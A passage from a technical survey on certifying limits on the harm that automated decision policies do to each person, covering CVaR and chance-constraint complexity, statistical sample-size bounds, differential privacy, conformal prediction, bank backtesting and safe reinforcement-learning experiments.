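$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \mathbf{1}[s = s_0] + \sum_{s',a'} x(s',a')\,P(s \mid s',a'),$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. Křetínský and Meggendorfer compare such equations to Kirchhoff's law for electric circuits, since whatever flows into a state must flow out again. If action $a$ in state $s$ does harm $h_i(s,a)$ to person $i$ on average, the limit on that person's expected harm is

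$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,h_i(s,a) \le r.$$

The objective and constraints are linear, so a linear program finds the most useful policy that satisfies the limits. In state $s$, this policy chooses each action $a$ with probability proportional to the solution's value of $x(s,a)$.

The solution may be a lottery. Suppose a hospital must make either Ann or Ben wait, and waiting carries a 0.004 risk of injury. With a limit of 0.002 per person, the only solution is a fair coin toss. Anyone who objects to lotteries like policy D, which always injures one person chosen at random, has to rule them out explicitly.

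Limits for 1,000 people add only 1,000 inequalities to a program that already has one equation per state. The number of states is the bigger problem. If each of $N$ people can be healthy or ill and the system's decisions depend on who is ill, there are $2^N$ states, which is about a million for 20 people and more than $10^{300}$ for 1,000. When people don't affect one another and the system treats each separately, one small program per person is enough.

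A limit on each person's probability of being harmed at all is harder to plan for, because the model's state has to include whether each person has already been harmed. For a fixed policy, the verifier can check one person at a time and add only that person's record, so each check at most doubles the number of states. A search for a policy that satisfies all the limits may have to keep all $N$ people's records at once, which multiplies the number of states by up to $2^N$.

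### One CVaR limit or several

Křetínský and Meggendorfer's complexity results cover two kinds of model. In one, the final state of a run determines the harm, as when a course of treatment ends in recovery, disability or death. In the other, a run never ends and harm is a long-run average, such as injuries per day. The long-run average is a poor measure of disasters, because an accident that injures 1,000 people on the first day adds nothing to an average over infinitely many days.

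For both kinds of model, they show how to decide in polynomial time whether some policy meets a CVaR limit. Polynomial time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Deciding still takes polynomial time if the policy must also meet an expected-harm limit and a chance constraint on the same quantity.

When the final state determines the harm, the method extends the linear program above. Let $x_s$ be the probability of ending in final state $s$, where the harm is $h(s)$, and guess a value $t$ for the value-at-risk. The worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes must include every final state with harm above $t$, and it can include part of the probability of those with harm exactly $t$. Writing $u_s$ for the part of $x_s$ that belongs to this worst fraction, the CVaR limit $d$ becomes

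$$\sum_s u_s = \alpha, \qquad \sum_s u_s\,h(s) \le \alpha d.$$

Both conditions are linear once $t$ is fixed. The value-at-risk must equal the harm in one of the final states, so the verifier sets up one linear program for each level of harm and checks whether any of them has a solution.

One of Křetínský and Meggendorfer's examples, restated in terms of harm, shows why the best policy may have to be random. Action $a$ always injures five people. Action $b$ injures ten people with probability 0.1 and nobody otherwise. Suppose the specification requires an expected harm of at most 4 and a CVaR of at most 8 at $\alpha = 0.05$. Action $a$ fails because its expected harm is 5, and action $b$ fails because its CVaR is 10. Choosing $a$ with probability 0.75 and $b$ otherwise gives an expected harm of 4 and a CVaR of 7.5, which meets both limits.

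At a different tail size, $\alpha = 0.2$, mixing the same two actions raises the CVaR. Each action alone has a CVaR of 5, but tossing a coin between them gives 6.25, because the worst fifth of the mixed runs consists of all the ten-injury runs plus some five-injury runs from action $a$. Under a CVaR limit of 5, a policy can therefore choose either action but cannot randomize between them.

Several CVaR limits are hard to satisfy together. Křetínský and Meggendorfer show this by encoding 3-SAT, a standard hard problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause in a given list. In their encoding, a definite choice between two actions represents whether a variable is true or false.

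In their construction, the model picks a variable at random and the policy chooses its value. Half of the runs then lead to outcomes like those of $a$ and $b$, with a separate CVaR limit for each variable that prevents the policy from mixing the two values. The other half move to a random clause that the chosen value satisfies, and a further limit for each clause requires some runs to reach that clause. A policy that meets all the limits exists exactly when some assignment satisfies all the clauses. Deciding whether such a policy exists is therefore NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can always do it unless P = NP.

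The problem's hardness depends on letting the number of limits grow with the problem. When the final state determines the harm and the number of CVaR limits is fixed, the verifier can try every combination of guesses in polynomial time. With 100 levels of harm, three limits require up to a million linear programs, and ten require up to $10^{20}$. For long-run averages with several CVaR limits, Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove only that a polynomial amount of memory is enough.

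A separate CVaR limit for each of 1,000 people is therefore a specification to avoid. But one CVaR limit on total harm combined with an expected-harm limit for each person needs only one guess, because the individual limits are ordinary inequalities. This combination accepted policy A and rejected B and C in the opening example. It remains tractable when the final state determines everyone's harm and the number of final states is manageable. Checking a fixed policy is easier because the verifier can check each limit separately, so even many CVaR limits take only polynomial time in these two kinds of model.

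### Harm that accumulates over a run

Many systems can cause harm at any step, and the choice of limit makes a larger difference when the specification limits the total harm. The table shows what researchers know about deciding whether a policy exists that meets a single limit.

| Limit on the total | Steps can only add to the total | Steps can also reduce the total |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | polynomial time | polynomial time |
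| Chance constraint | exponential time | no known algorithm |
| CVaR | exponential time | no known algorithm |

Chance constraints are harder to check than limits on averages. Suppose a system can have 50 different accidents, each occurring independently with probability one half and each injuring a different number of people. The expected number of injuries is half the sum of the 50 numbers. The probability of staying within a budget of $B$ injuries is the fraction of the $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) combinations of accidents whose injuries add up to at most $B$.

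Haase and Kiefer's *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (2014) uses this kind of counting problem to show that the difficulty is real. Its models have nonnegative whole-number costs. For a fixed policy in a model without loops, deciding whether the probability of staying within budget reaches a threshold is complete for the complexity class PP. A fast algorithm for this problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP and for many that seem harder. With loops, the problem can still be solved using a polynomial amount of memory.

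Choosing a policy is even harder. Without loops, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. With loops, Haase and Kiefer prove that it takes exponential time in the worst case if the specification can combine several conditions on the total. They left open whether a single budget is as hard. The same bounds apply if the verifier checks whether every possible policy stays within budget, a natural question for an untrusted AI system.

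These results are less of an obstacle when the numbers are small. The straightforward algorithm copies each state once for every value of the accumulated-harm variable, up to the budget. Its running time is polynomial in the budget, but can grow exponentially with the number of digits needed to write the budget down. A limit on five or more injuries needs six copies of each state, whereas a limit of £10 million in losses, counted in pence, needs about a billion.

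A verifier can reduce the number of levels to about 10,000 by rounding every loss up to the next £1,000. The result is still a valid upper bound on the risk, but it can overstate the total loss by nearly £100,000 in a run with 100 losses.

Per-person caps can be checked in polynomial time. Haase and Kiefer cite a method for finding the smallest budget that every policy is certain to stay within. A verifier can apply it to one person at a time to learn whether the system could exceed that person's cap.

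Finding a useful policy that respects a cap is much harder. Deciding whether a policy can guarantee a given amount of useful work while keeping harm within a fixed budget takes exponential time in the worst case. McMahan and Zhu (2023) prove in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that even approximating the best policy is NP-hard in general when a system must stay within its budget at every point in a run. Their algorithms are efficient when costs can be written with few digits. Under some conditions on the size of the costs, they can also find a nearly optimal policy that may exceed the budget slightly.

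*Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* (Meggendorfer, 2022) gives two methods for CVaR when costs add up until a run reaches its goal. One uses linear programs and the other refines estimates step by step. A prototype handled several models of moderate size, so the exponential worst case doesn't rule out practical use.

If the total can fall as well as rise, the copies of each state might have to cover infinitely many levels. Piribauer and Baier show that an algorithm for either chance constraints or CVaR limits in such models would also solve the Positivity problem, which has been open for decades.

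In some sequences, such as the Fibonacci numbers, each term is a fixed weighted sum of the previous few. The Positivity problem is to find a method for deciding whether any given sequence of this kind ever becomes negative. According to *A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (Bacik, Karimov and colleagues, 2026), a general method exists only for sequences in which each term depends on at most five earlier ones. An algorithm for Positivity would also solve the Skolem problem, which is to decide whether such a sequence ever equals zero. The Skolem problem was still open in November 2026, according to *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (2026).

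Piribauer and Baier construct a decision process in which the advantage of one action over another depends on the total so far. At successive totals, the advantage equals successive terms of the sequence. Always choosing the first action is best exactly when no term is negative, so finding the best policy would determine whether the sequence has a negative term.

This result applies to specifications that subtract benefits from harms, for example by setting lives saved against lives lost, but it doesn't apply directly to total harm $T$, because $T$ never falls. This is a practical reason to keep benefits out of the harm variable and limit them separately.

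The problem can arise even for averages when every number is nonnegative. Piribauer and Baier prove the same kind of hardness for a model with two nonnegative tallies, where the final state determines which one counts. A specification could have this problem if it counted one list of harms after a successful treatment and another after a failed one.

### A recursion that can understate CVaR

Chow and colleagues tried to avoid tracking accumulated harm in their planning method by tracking the size of the tail instead. They interpret CVaR using an imagined adversary who changes the probabilities of next states. When the adversary multiplies the probability of a next state by some factor, the method multiplies the tail size by the same factor. Tail sizes lie between 0 and 1, which makes them easier to put on a grid than unbounded amounts of harm.

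*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) traces the method's failure to find the best policy to its recursion, which can give the wrong CVaR even when the policy is given. The paper states this result for rewards. In terms of harm, the recursion can understate CVaR but never overstates it, so any error makes a policy look safer than it is.

A simplified version of their example shows how this happens. Suppose a run goes to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and nobody is injured in state 2. In state 1, if the tail size is at most 0.5, the policy takes an action that injures ten people. Otherwise, it takes an action that injures two. The tail size starts at 0.5.

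If the adversary leaves the probabilities unchanged, the tail size in state 1 is 0.5, the policy injures ten people there, and the average is 5. If the adversary doubles the probability of state 1, the tail size rises to 1 and the policy switches to the action that injures only two. The recursion therefore returns 5. But the policy that actually runs injures ten people in half of all runs, so its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ is 10. A verifier that relied on the recursion would wrongly certify that the policy meets a limit of 6.

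Godbout and Durand prove that the recursion is exact for policies that depend only on the current state. They also show that sometimes no single policy based on the state and the current tail size is optimal for every initial tail size $\alpha$. In their example, initial tail sizes of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a tail size of 0.5 in the same state, but each requires a different action there. Their analysis covers fixed-length runs and deterministic policies.

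The specification's writers therefore need to fix $\alpha$ before anyone searches for a policy. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula is safer for checking the result, because a poor choice of $z$ can only overstate CVaR.

### The cost of deciding whether an action caused harm

So far the model has supplied the amount of harm at each step. If the specification uses Beckers and colleagues' causal definition of harm, working out that amount can itself be hard, even for one person in a fully known situation.

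Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether there was harm is complete for DP, the class of problems that combine an NP search with a check that rules out every candidate. The verifier has to search for an alternative action, and a set of facts to hold fixed, under which the person would have been better off. It also has to confirm that no smaller part of the action is enough to count as the cause, which requires ruling out every smaller candidate. Computing the amount of harm takes only a few more steps, because the verifier can repeatedly halve the range of possible amounts. With 1,000 possible amounts, about ten yes-or-no questions to an NP solver would be enough.

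Beckers and colleagues don't expect this to be a major obstacle in practice. Many cases involve few variables, and 20 yes-or-no variables have only about a million combinations. They suspect that large policy decisions will have symmetries that simplify the calculation, although they don't prove it. Such symmetries seem more likely when a policy treats many people alike than when the worry is that it singles someone out.

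Another shortcut is to count an action as a cause only if the outcome would have been different without it, with no other facts held fixed. The verifier then only compares the available actions. Beckers and colleagues say this test is often sufficient, but it doesn't reproduce some of the judgements that motivated their definition. For example, bombing the refugee camp would no longer count as harm, because the refugees would have died anyway.

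An expected-harm limit needs this calculation for every person and every possible situation, weighted by probability. A specification that compares the probability of harm under two actions avoids it.

### Differential privacy as a per-person guarantee

All the methods above need a model of the people affected. Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, limits one kind of harm to each person without such a model. It applies to programs that compute a result, such as the number of patients who had a side effect, from a database of personal records.

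A randomised program $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record and any set $S$ of outputs,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D') \in S).$$

Suppose a person's record can affect them only through the program's output, for example because an insurer reads the published statistics. Their expected harm is then at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times what it would have been without their record. With $\varepsilon = \log 2$, including the record at most doubles their expected harm. This holds for any kind of nonnegative harm, whatever the insurer does with the output and whatever else it knows.

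The standard way to publish a count privately is to add Laplace noise, a random value $v$ with probability density proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon|v|}$. One person's record changes the true count by at most 1, and shifting the noise by 1 changes its density at any point by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, which proves the privacy guarantee. Because the count treats all records alike, one proof covers everyone, regardless of how many people there are or what their records contain, whereas a linear program needs a separate inequality for each person.

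The guarantee limits how much a person's record adds to their risk, but not the risk itself. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may charge every smoker more, including those who weren't in the study. A hospital scheduler that ignores all records and always drops the patient in bed 12 is perfectly private, with $\varepsilon = 0$, but it is still policy B. To prove that nobody's risk exceeds 0.002 when $\varepsilon = \log 2$, a verifier would also have to show that each person's risk without their record is at most 0.001, which again requires a world model.

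Protection also weakens for groups. Each person whose records change multiplies the bound by $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the factor for a group of $k$ people is $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this factor is about 1.1 for one person, 2.7 for ten people and 22,000 for a hundred. Differential privacy therefore does little to prevent harm that follows from what the data reveal about a whole village. It also doesn't limit how many people are harmed together, because each person's guarantee covers only their own probability of harm.

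This protection makes answers less accurate. Laplace noise changes a count by $1/\varepsilon$ on average, or ten people when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. An error of that size hardly matters in a survey of a million people, but it would make a count of five injuries useless. Limiting the factor to 2 for any group of ten people requires $\varepsilon$ of about 0.07 and an average error of about 14, compared with 1.4 if the limit applies only to individuals. Privacy losses from separate answers can also add up. After 100 answers with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each, the simplest bound on the factor for one person is $e^{10}$, the same as for a group of a hundred people after one answer.

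Some useful systems can't meet the definition. If a medical adviser had to satisfy it with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for each patient's own record, it could be at most about 1.1 times as likely to recommend insulin to someone with diabetes as it would be if their record showed no diabetes. The definition suits statistics about many people, where no single record should matter much, but it rules out most advice tailored to one person.

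A guarantee with a correct proof can still fail in code. In 2012, Ilya Mironov showed that common implementations of Laplace noise could reveal the private answer because computers round decimal numbers. Some outputs were possible with one true count but impossible with the next, so anyone who saw such an output could rule out one of the two counts.

SampCert (de Medeiros et al., 2024) addresses this with computer-checked proofs. The library has more than 12,000 lines of proof in the language Lean, covering the theory of differential privacy and programs that generate Laplace and Gaussian noise in whole numbers, which avoids the rounding problem. Amazon Web Services uses SampCert's algorithms in a commercial product.

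The proofs assume a reliable source of random bits, and their guarantees apply to records, which may not correspond exactly to people. If a patient appears twice in the database, their risk can increase by a factor of up to $e^{2\varepsilon}$ instead of $e^{\varepsilon}$.

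## Statistical results on what samples can certify

Some world models are programs too complicated to analyse, and for some systems the only evidence is a record of what happened. In these cases, a verifier can collect a sample of runs and use statistics to bound the harm. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) explains that this works for any model a computer can execute, because the verifier doesn't have to explore every state. However, the result holds only with some level of confidence. At 95% confidence, the method may give a wrong bound in up to 5% of uses.

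### Counting runs without an injury

Suppose that $n$ independent runs all end without an injury. If the probability of injury per run were $p$, the chance of seeing this would be $(1-p)^n$. A verifier that accepts an error rate of $\delta$ can rule out every $p$ for which this chance is below $\delta$. To certify that the risk is below $p$, it therefore needs about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}$$

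clean runs. At 95% confidence, $\ln 20$ is about 3, so the number of runs is roughly 3 divided by the risk. Certifying a risk below 0.001 takes 2,995 clean runs. The same count works for any yes-or-no event, such as five or more injuries, so it can also certify a chance constraint.

A test planned to tolerate one bad run needs about 4,700 runs, and a test that tolerates two needs about 6,300. The verifier has to choose the plan in advance. A system whose risk is exactly 0.001 has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 runs without an injury, so a developer who restarts the count after every injury has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. Budde and colleagues warn against a similar mistake, recalculating a bound until it looks good enough. They recommend checking only at sample sizes of $n$, $4n$, $9n$ and so on, and halving the permitted error at each check, so the errors never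 total more than $\delta$.

A per-person risk limit is a separate claim about each person. To be 95% confident about all 1,000 people, the verifier can divide the 5% error equally among them, which leaves 0.005% each. Certifying a risk below 0.001 for one person then takes $\ln(20{,}000)/0.001$, or about 9,900, observations without harm. If every run records the outcome for everyone, the same 9,900 runs are enough for the whole population, even if harms to different people are correlated. If each run records only one person's outcome, as when a medical adviser sees one patient at a time, the verifier needs 9,900 observations of each person, or 9.9 million in total.

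Population size matters little when every run shows everyone. For a million people, the count rises only to about 16,800 runs.

All these counts assume that nobody gets hurt, which is unrealistic for a system with a tolerable but real risk. Policy A, under which everyone's risk is 0.001, meets a ceiling of 0.002. A test that allows no injuries would need about 4,950 runs to certify that everyone's risk is within this ceiling, but under policy A each person has less than a 1% chance of going that many runs without injury. A test that allows some injuries needs about 90,000 runs to have a good chance of certifying the policy for everyone. That is easy in a simulator, but in the real world those runs would cause about 90,000 injuries.

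Pooling observations of different people requires far fewer observations, but it proves less. If the verifier picks people at random, 2,995 observations without an injury certify only that the average risk is below 0.001. If the system always injures one particular person in a population of 100,000, a sample of that size has a 97% chance of missing that person.

### Bounding the whole distribution

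Statistical model checkers used to estimate only probabilities and averages. Budde and colleagues extended them to quantiles and CVaR using the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. Let $F(t)$ be the true probability that harm is at most $t$, and $\hat F(t)$ the share of $n$ sampled runs in which it is. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat F(t) - F(t)| \le \Delta \quad \text{for every } t \text{ at once}, \qquad \Delta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

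Because this covers every level of harm at once, one sample gives bounds on the mean, every quantile and CVaR without dividing the error probability among them.

To find the highest mean that the inequality allows, the verifier moves a probability of $\Delta$ from the least harmful runs in the sample to the worst possible outcome. If harm has no limit, the inequality gives no finite upper bound on the mean.

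This happened with *coupon*, one of Budde and colleagues' example models, which has 17 billion states. The quantity of interest is a number of draws. The average over 1,000 simulated runs was 12.90, but the confidence interval for the true mean runs from 11.82 to infinity, because the method assumes no maximum. The 0.3-quantile, the smallest number of draws that suffices in at least 30% of runs, lies between 10 and 11. A quantile depends on how many outcomes are larger but not on how much larger they are, so a tiny probability of a very large value hardly affects it.

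Their interval for CVaR is also finite, from 7.28 to 9.21, but it is for the average of the lowest 30% of outcomes. That is the relevant tail for rewards but not for harm, where the highest values are the worst. The average of those highest values has the same problem as the mean. Treating harm as a negative reward doesn't help, because the method requires nonnegative values.

An upper bound on the CVaR of harm therefore needs a known maximum, $b$. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, give the bound

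$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(T) \le \frac{\Delta}{\alpha}\, b + \Big(1 - \frac{\Delta}{\alpha}\Big)\,\hat C_{\alpha-\Delta},$$

where $\hat C_{\alpha-\Delta}$ is the sample's own CVaR for a slightly smaller tail. (Their $\Delta$ is a little smaller, because they bound only one side.) If $\Delta$ is at least as large as $\alpha$, the bound is simply $b$.

For harms with no natural maximum, such as financial losses, *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) gives bounds that rely instead on an assumption about the tail, for example that large harms become rarer at least as fast as under a bell curve. This assumption is hard to justify for safety because it concerns disasters that the sample probably doesn't contain.

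### The number of runs a CVaR limit needs

Suppose harm can't exceed 1,000 injuries and the verifier has a million runs. At 95% confidence, $\Delta$ is about 0.00136. Moving that much probability to an outcome with 1,000 injuries adds about 1.4 injuries to the mean. CVaR divides by the size of the tail, so at $\alpha = 0.01$ the margin is a hundred times larger, about 136 injuries. Policy A's true CVaR is 4.4, and the method would need about 590 million runs to certify that it is below 10.

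Methods tighter than the DKW inequality help a great deal, because DKW allows the same error everywhere in the distribution, while a sample estimates the probability of rare events much more precisely than that of common ones. If an event never occurs in a million runs, the zero-failure rule bounds its probability at 0.000003, about 450 times smaller than $\Delta$.

Pariente and Indelman quote a theorem by Brown with a margin of

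$$b\,\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\delta)}{\alpha n}},$$

or about 45 in this example. It improves on DKW because it divides by the square root of $\alpha$ instead of $\alpha$ itself. The theorem requires a continuous distribution, which a count of injuries doesn't have. The verifier can get around this by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the total for each run, which raises CVaR by at most 1.

*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives a bound whose margin depends on the true CVaR as well as the maximum, so the margin is small when the CVaR is small. The true CVaR is unknown, but the verifier can use the largest value that satisfies the inequality. The table shows the upper bounds on CVaR after a million runs, assuming the sample reflects each policy's true probabilities.

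| Method | No injuries in any run | Policy A (true CVaR 4.4) | Policy C (true CVaR 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKW inequality | 136 | 140 | 236 |
| Brown's theorem | 46 | 50 | 146 |
| *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* | 1.1 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Zero-failure rule | 0.3 | does not apply | does not apply |

With a limit of 10, only the 2020 bound can certify policy A, and none of the applicable methods certifies policy C, which is the correct result. The choice of method can therefore matter more than the number of runs.

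The zero-failure rule is enough for a system that never injures anyone in testing. If the probability of any injury is at most $p$, expected harm is at most $1{,}000p$ and CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$ is at most $100{,}000p$. About 3,000 runs without injury therefore certify an expected harm of at most 1, and about 30,000 certify a CVaR of at most 10.

### Guarantees for each description of a person

When a verifier can't observe each person many times, it has to learn about one person from others. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who tells patients the range by which a drug will lower their blood pressure, such as 10–15 mmHg. A marginal guarantee means that at least 95% of these statements are true on average over all patients. A conditional guarantee requires the same rate among patients of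 every description, which might include age, family history and symptoms.

Marginal guarantees are easy to obtain, even with no knowledge of how outcomes are distributed. Split conformal prediction trains a predictor on part of the data and measures its errors on the rest. With 999 patients held back, the doctor finds the 950th smallest error and extends an interval that far on either side of each new prediction. A new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among all 1,000 errors, so the interval contains the true outcome at least 95% of the time.

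But this allows errors to concentrate on a few people. If 4% of patients are under 25, the doctor could be wrong about all of them and right about 99% of the others, and still be right 95% of the time overall.

A theorem that Barber and colleagues credit to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman rules out a useful conditional guarantee without further assumptions when descriptions vary continuously, so that no exact description has positive probability. Any method that guarantees 95% accuracy for almost every description, whatever the distribution, must then give intervals of infinite average length.

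The reason is that the sample almost certainly contains no one from a small enough group of patients who nearly match a given description. If the drug had a very different effect on this group alone, the data would look the same, so the method would give the same interval. Yet the guarantee requires that interval to include the different effect about 95% of the time. The same argument applies to any possible effect, so the interval has to include almost every possible effect.

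The argument also applies to per-person risk limits. The sample would look the same even if the system were certain to injure everyone in the tiny group. Without assumptions about how risk varies between similar people, no sample can certify a risk below 1 for people who fit one exact description.

The theorem doesn't apply if the specification uses so few characteristics that many people share each description. However, certification can still require a huge number of observations. With 20 yes-or-no characteristics, there are about a million descriptions. Certifying a risk below 0.001 for all of them would take about 16,850 clean observations of each, or nearly 18 billion in total.

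Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee that covers every group above a certain size, such as 10% of patients. Simply requiring 99.5% accuracy overall ensures 95% accuracy in every such group, because even if all the errors fell within one group of that size, they would affect only 5% of its members. They proved that no distribution-free method can do essentially better. The guarantee has to cover groups that nobody named in advance, including any group in which the errors are concentrated.

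The same arithmetic works for harm. To guarantee an average risk of at most 0.002 in every group that contains at least 1% of the population, the verifier can certify an average risk of at most 0.00002 overall. This takes about 150,000 clean observations of randomly chosen people, far fewer than 18 billion, but someone in such a group could still face a risk much higher than 0.002.

More useful guarantees are possible if the specification defines the groups in advance, since the verifier can then apply the method to each group separately. Barber and colleagues also allow overlapping groups, such as all patients within some distance of a given patient. Their method gives nearly the best possible intervals when the family of groups is simple compared with the amount of data. But they prove that, for a slightly stronger guarantee, groups defined by distance are no better than arbitrary groups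 once each patient's description contains more than twice as many measurements as the sample has patients (more than 2,000 measurements each for a sample of 1,000).

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, instead limit how often the error rate can be high. Let $A$ be the error rate in a randomly chosen neighbourhood of similar patients, and $\eta$ the target rate. Their guarantee is

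$$\mathbb{E}[A^k] \le \eta^k, \qquad \text{which implies} \qquad P(A \ge t) \le \left(\frac{\eta}{t}\right)^k.$$

With $k = 1$, this limits only the average error rate, while larger values of $k$ bring it closer to a guarantee for every neighbourhood. For a target of 0.1, at most a quarter of neighbourhoods can have an error rate of 0.2 or more when $k = 2$, and at most an eighth when $k = 3$.

For $k = 2$, the method draws neighbourhoods at random, assigns two patients to each and measures how often the predictions fail for both. In a neighbourhood with error rate $A$, two independent predictions both fail with probability $A^2$, so the frequency of double failures provides information about the average of $A^2$. The method can't use exact patient descriptions in place of neighbourhoods, because the data usually contain only one patient with each description.

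This guarantee can be achieved without assumptions about the distribution, but it still allows concentrated harm. With a target of 0.1 and $k = 2$, the predictions could fail for everyone in up to 1% of neighbourhoods.

### Testing CVaR forecasts in bank regulation

Bank regulators have had to decide how to check a CVaR limit against real outcomes. The Basel Committee, which writes the international rules on how much capital banks must hold to cover trading losses, used to base the amount on 99% value-at-risk (VaR), for which $\alpha = 0.01$. It has since switched to CVaR, also called expected shortfall, and the current capital chapter of its *Internal models approach* sets the level at 97.5%, so $\alpha = 0.025$. For normally distributed losses the two measures are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations, but expected shortfall is higher if extreme losses are more common than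 under a normal distribution.

The rules require banks to calibrate expected shortfall to the worst 12 months for their portfolio in a period that goes back at least to 2007. For a risk with too little data to model, a bank uses a stress scenario, and if it can't offer one that its supervisor accepts, it must assume the maximum possible loss. The DKW bound similarly assigns the maximum possible loss to the probability that a sample leaves unaccounted for.

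The switch prompted a dispute over whether anyone could test forecasts of expected shortfall. A measure is elicitable if there is a scoring rule under which the correct forecast gets the best average score. Squared error is such a rule for the mean, and VaR has one too, but expected shortfall does not.

*What is the best risk measure in practice?* (Emmer, Kratz and Tasche, 2013) describes Gneiting's proof, which uses the fact that two situations with the same expected shortfall (CVaR) can have a different one when combined. The earlier system, for example, has a CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$ of 10 by day and 10 by night, but 14.95 over all runs. If a scoring rule always made the true CVaR the best forecast, 10 would score best both by day and by night, so it would also have the best average score over all runs. But the correct forecast over all runs is 14.95, so no such rule can exist.

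*On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) concluded that regulators can't use scoring rules to backtest expected shortfall, that is, to compare past forecasts with the losses that followed. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) explains that this matters less than it seems to, because scoring rules are for comparing forecasters. To check a single forecaster, a regulator only needs to test whether the losses are consistent with the forecasts, which doesn't require elicitability. A verifier doesn't need elicitability to bound a system's CVaR from a sample of runs either.

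They also present a partial solution, scoring forecasts of VaR and expected shortfall together. Emmer and colleagues give the intuition that once VaR is known, expected shortfall is the average loss beyond it, and averages have scoring rules. This removes the contradiction in the example because VaR is 10 by day and 0 by night, so a forecaster who reports both VaR and expected shortfall gives different forecasts for day and night.

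Fissler and colleagues simulated 250 trading days 10,000 times to compare kinds of test. The average return changed daily. One forecaster knew each day's average, while the other used only the long-run distribution. Traditional tests tended to accept the less informed forecaster because its forecasts were correct over all days together, which met a marginal standard but not a conditional one. A test that compared the two forecasters' scores detected the difference.

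They suggest that regulators could require a bank to show that its model beats a standard one, instead of having to prove the bank's model wrong themselves. The solution is partial because many scoring rules work for the pair, and regulators would have to choose one.

The Basel rules haven't adopted this approach. As of August 2026, the backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* still tests VaR, by counting the days in a 250-day period on which the bank's loss exceeded its 99% VaR. Up to four such days put the model in the green zone, and ten or more put it in the red zone, where the bank must hold more capital or may lose permission to use the model.

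This is a much weaker standard than certification. If exceptions are independent, a model whose losses exceed the forecast on 2% of days, twice the intended 1%, still has a 44% chance of landing in the green zone. From four exceptions in 250 days, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3.6%.

Individual trading desks face tests of VaR at both 97.5% and 99%. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) recommends testing several levels at once as an indirect check on expected shortfall. These tests count the losses that exceed VaR but don't measure how far they exceed it. A year of data would provide little information about that anyway. For 250 days, the DKW margin $\Delta$ is 0.086, which is larger than the 2.5% tail, so the bound on expected shortfall is the maximum possible loss. It would take nearly 3,000 trading days, or about 12 years, for the bound to fall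 below that maximum.

*The Fundamental Review of the Trading Book*, an empirical study of the reform, found that the backtests give banks no incentive to use better risk models. BMO and UBS, which are already subject to the new rules, chose the standardised approach over internal models, according to Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*. Wilkes (2026), in *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, reports that proposed reforms would probably increase the use of internal models only slightly.

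## Experiments with trained agents and generative models

A policy whose expected harm is within a budget can still cause average harm of up to ten times that budget in the worst tenth of outcomes. Experiments show how close trained systems come to this limit, and how much useful behaviour they lose when developers train them to stay well below it.

### Standard algorithms and their worst episodes

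Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard algorithms in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing safe reinforcement learning methods. In the three navigation tasks, a robot must reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. An episode is one attempt of up to 1,000 time steps. Each violation in a time step adds 1 to the episode's cost, and the budget is 25 per episode.

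All five algorithms try to keep the average cost within the budget. The three with "Lagrangian" in their names subtract a penalty for cost from the reward, and increase the penalty while the average cost is over the budget. CPO and FOCOPS build the limit into each update of the policy. After training, Tetteh and Fleming ran every policy for 100 new episodes and averaged the costs of the ten most costly, which estimates CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$. The return is the total reward per episode, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

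| Algorithm and task | Return | Mean cost | Mean of worst 10% | Share of cost in worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 24% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| FOCOPS, PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 26% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% |
| CPO, PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal2 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 40% |
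| SAC-Lagrangian, PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 89% |
| FOCOPS, PointButton1 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 29% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointButton1 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 45% |

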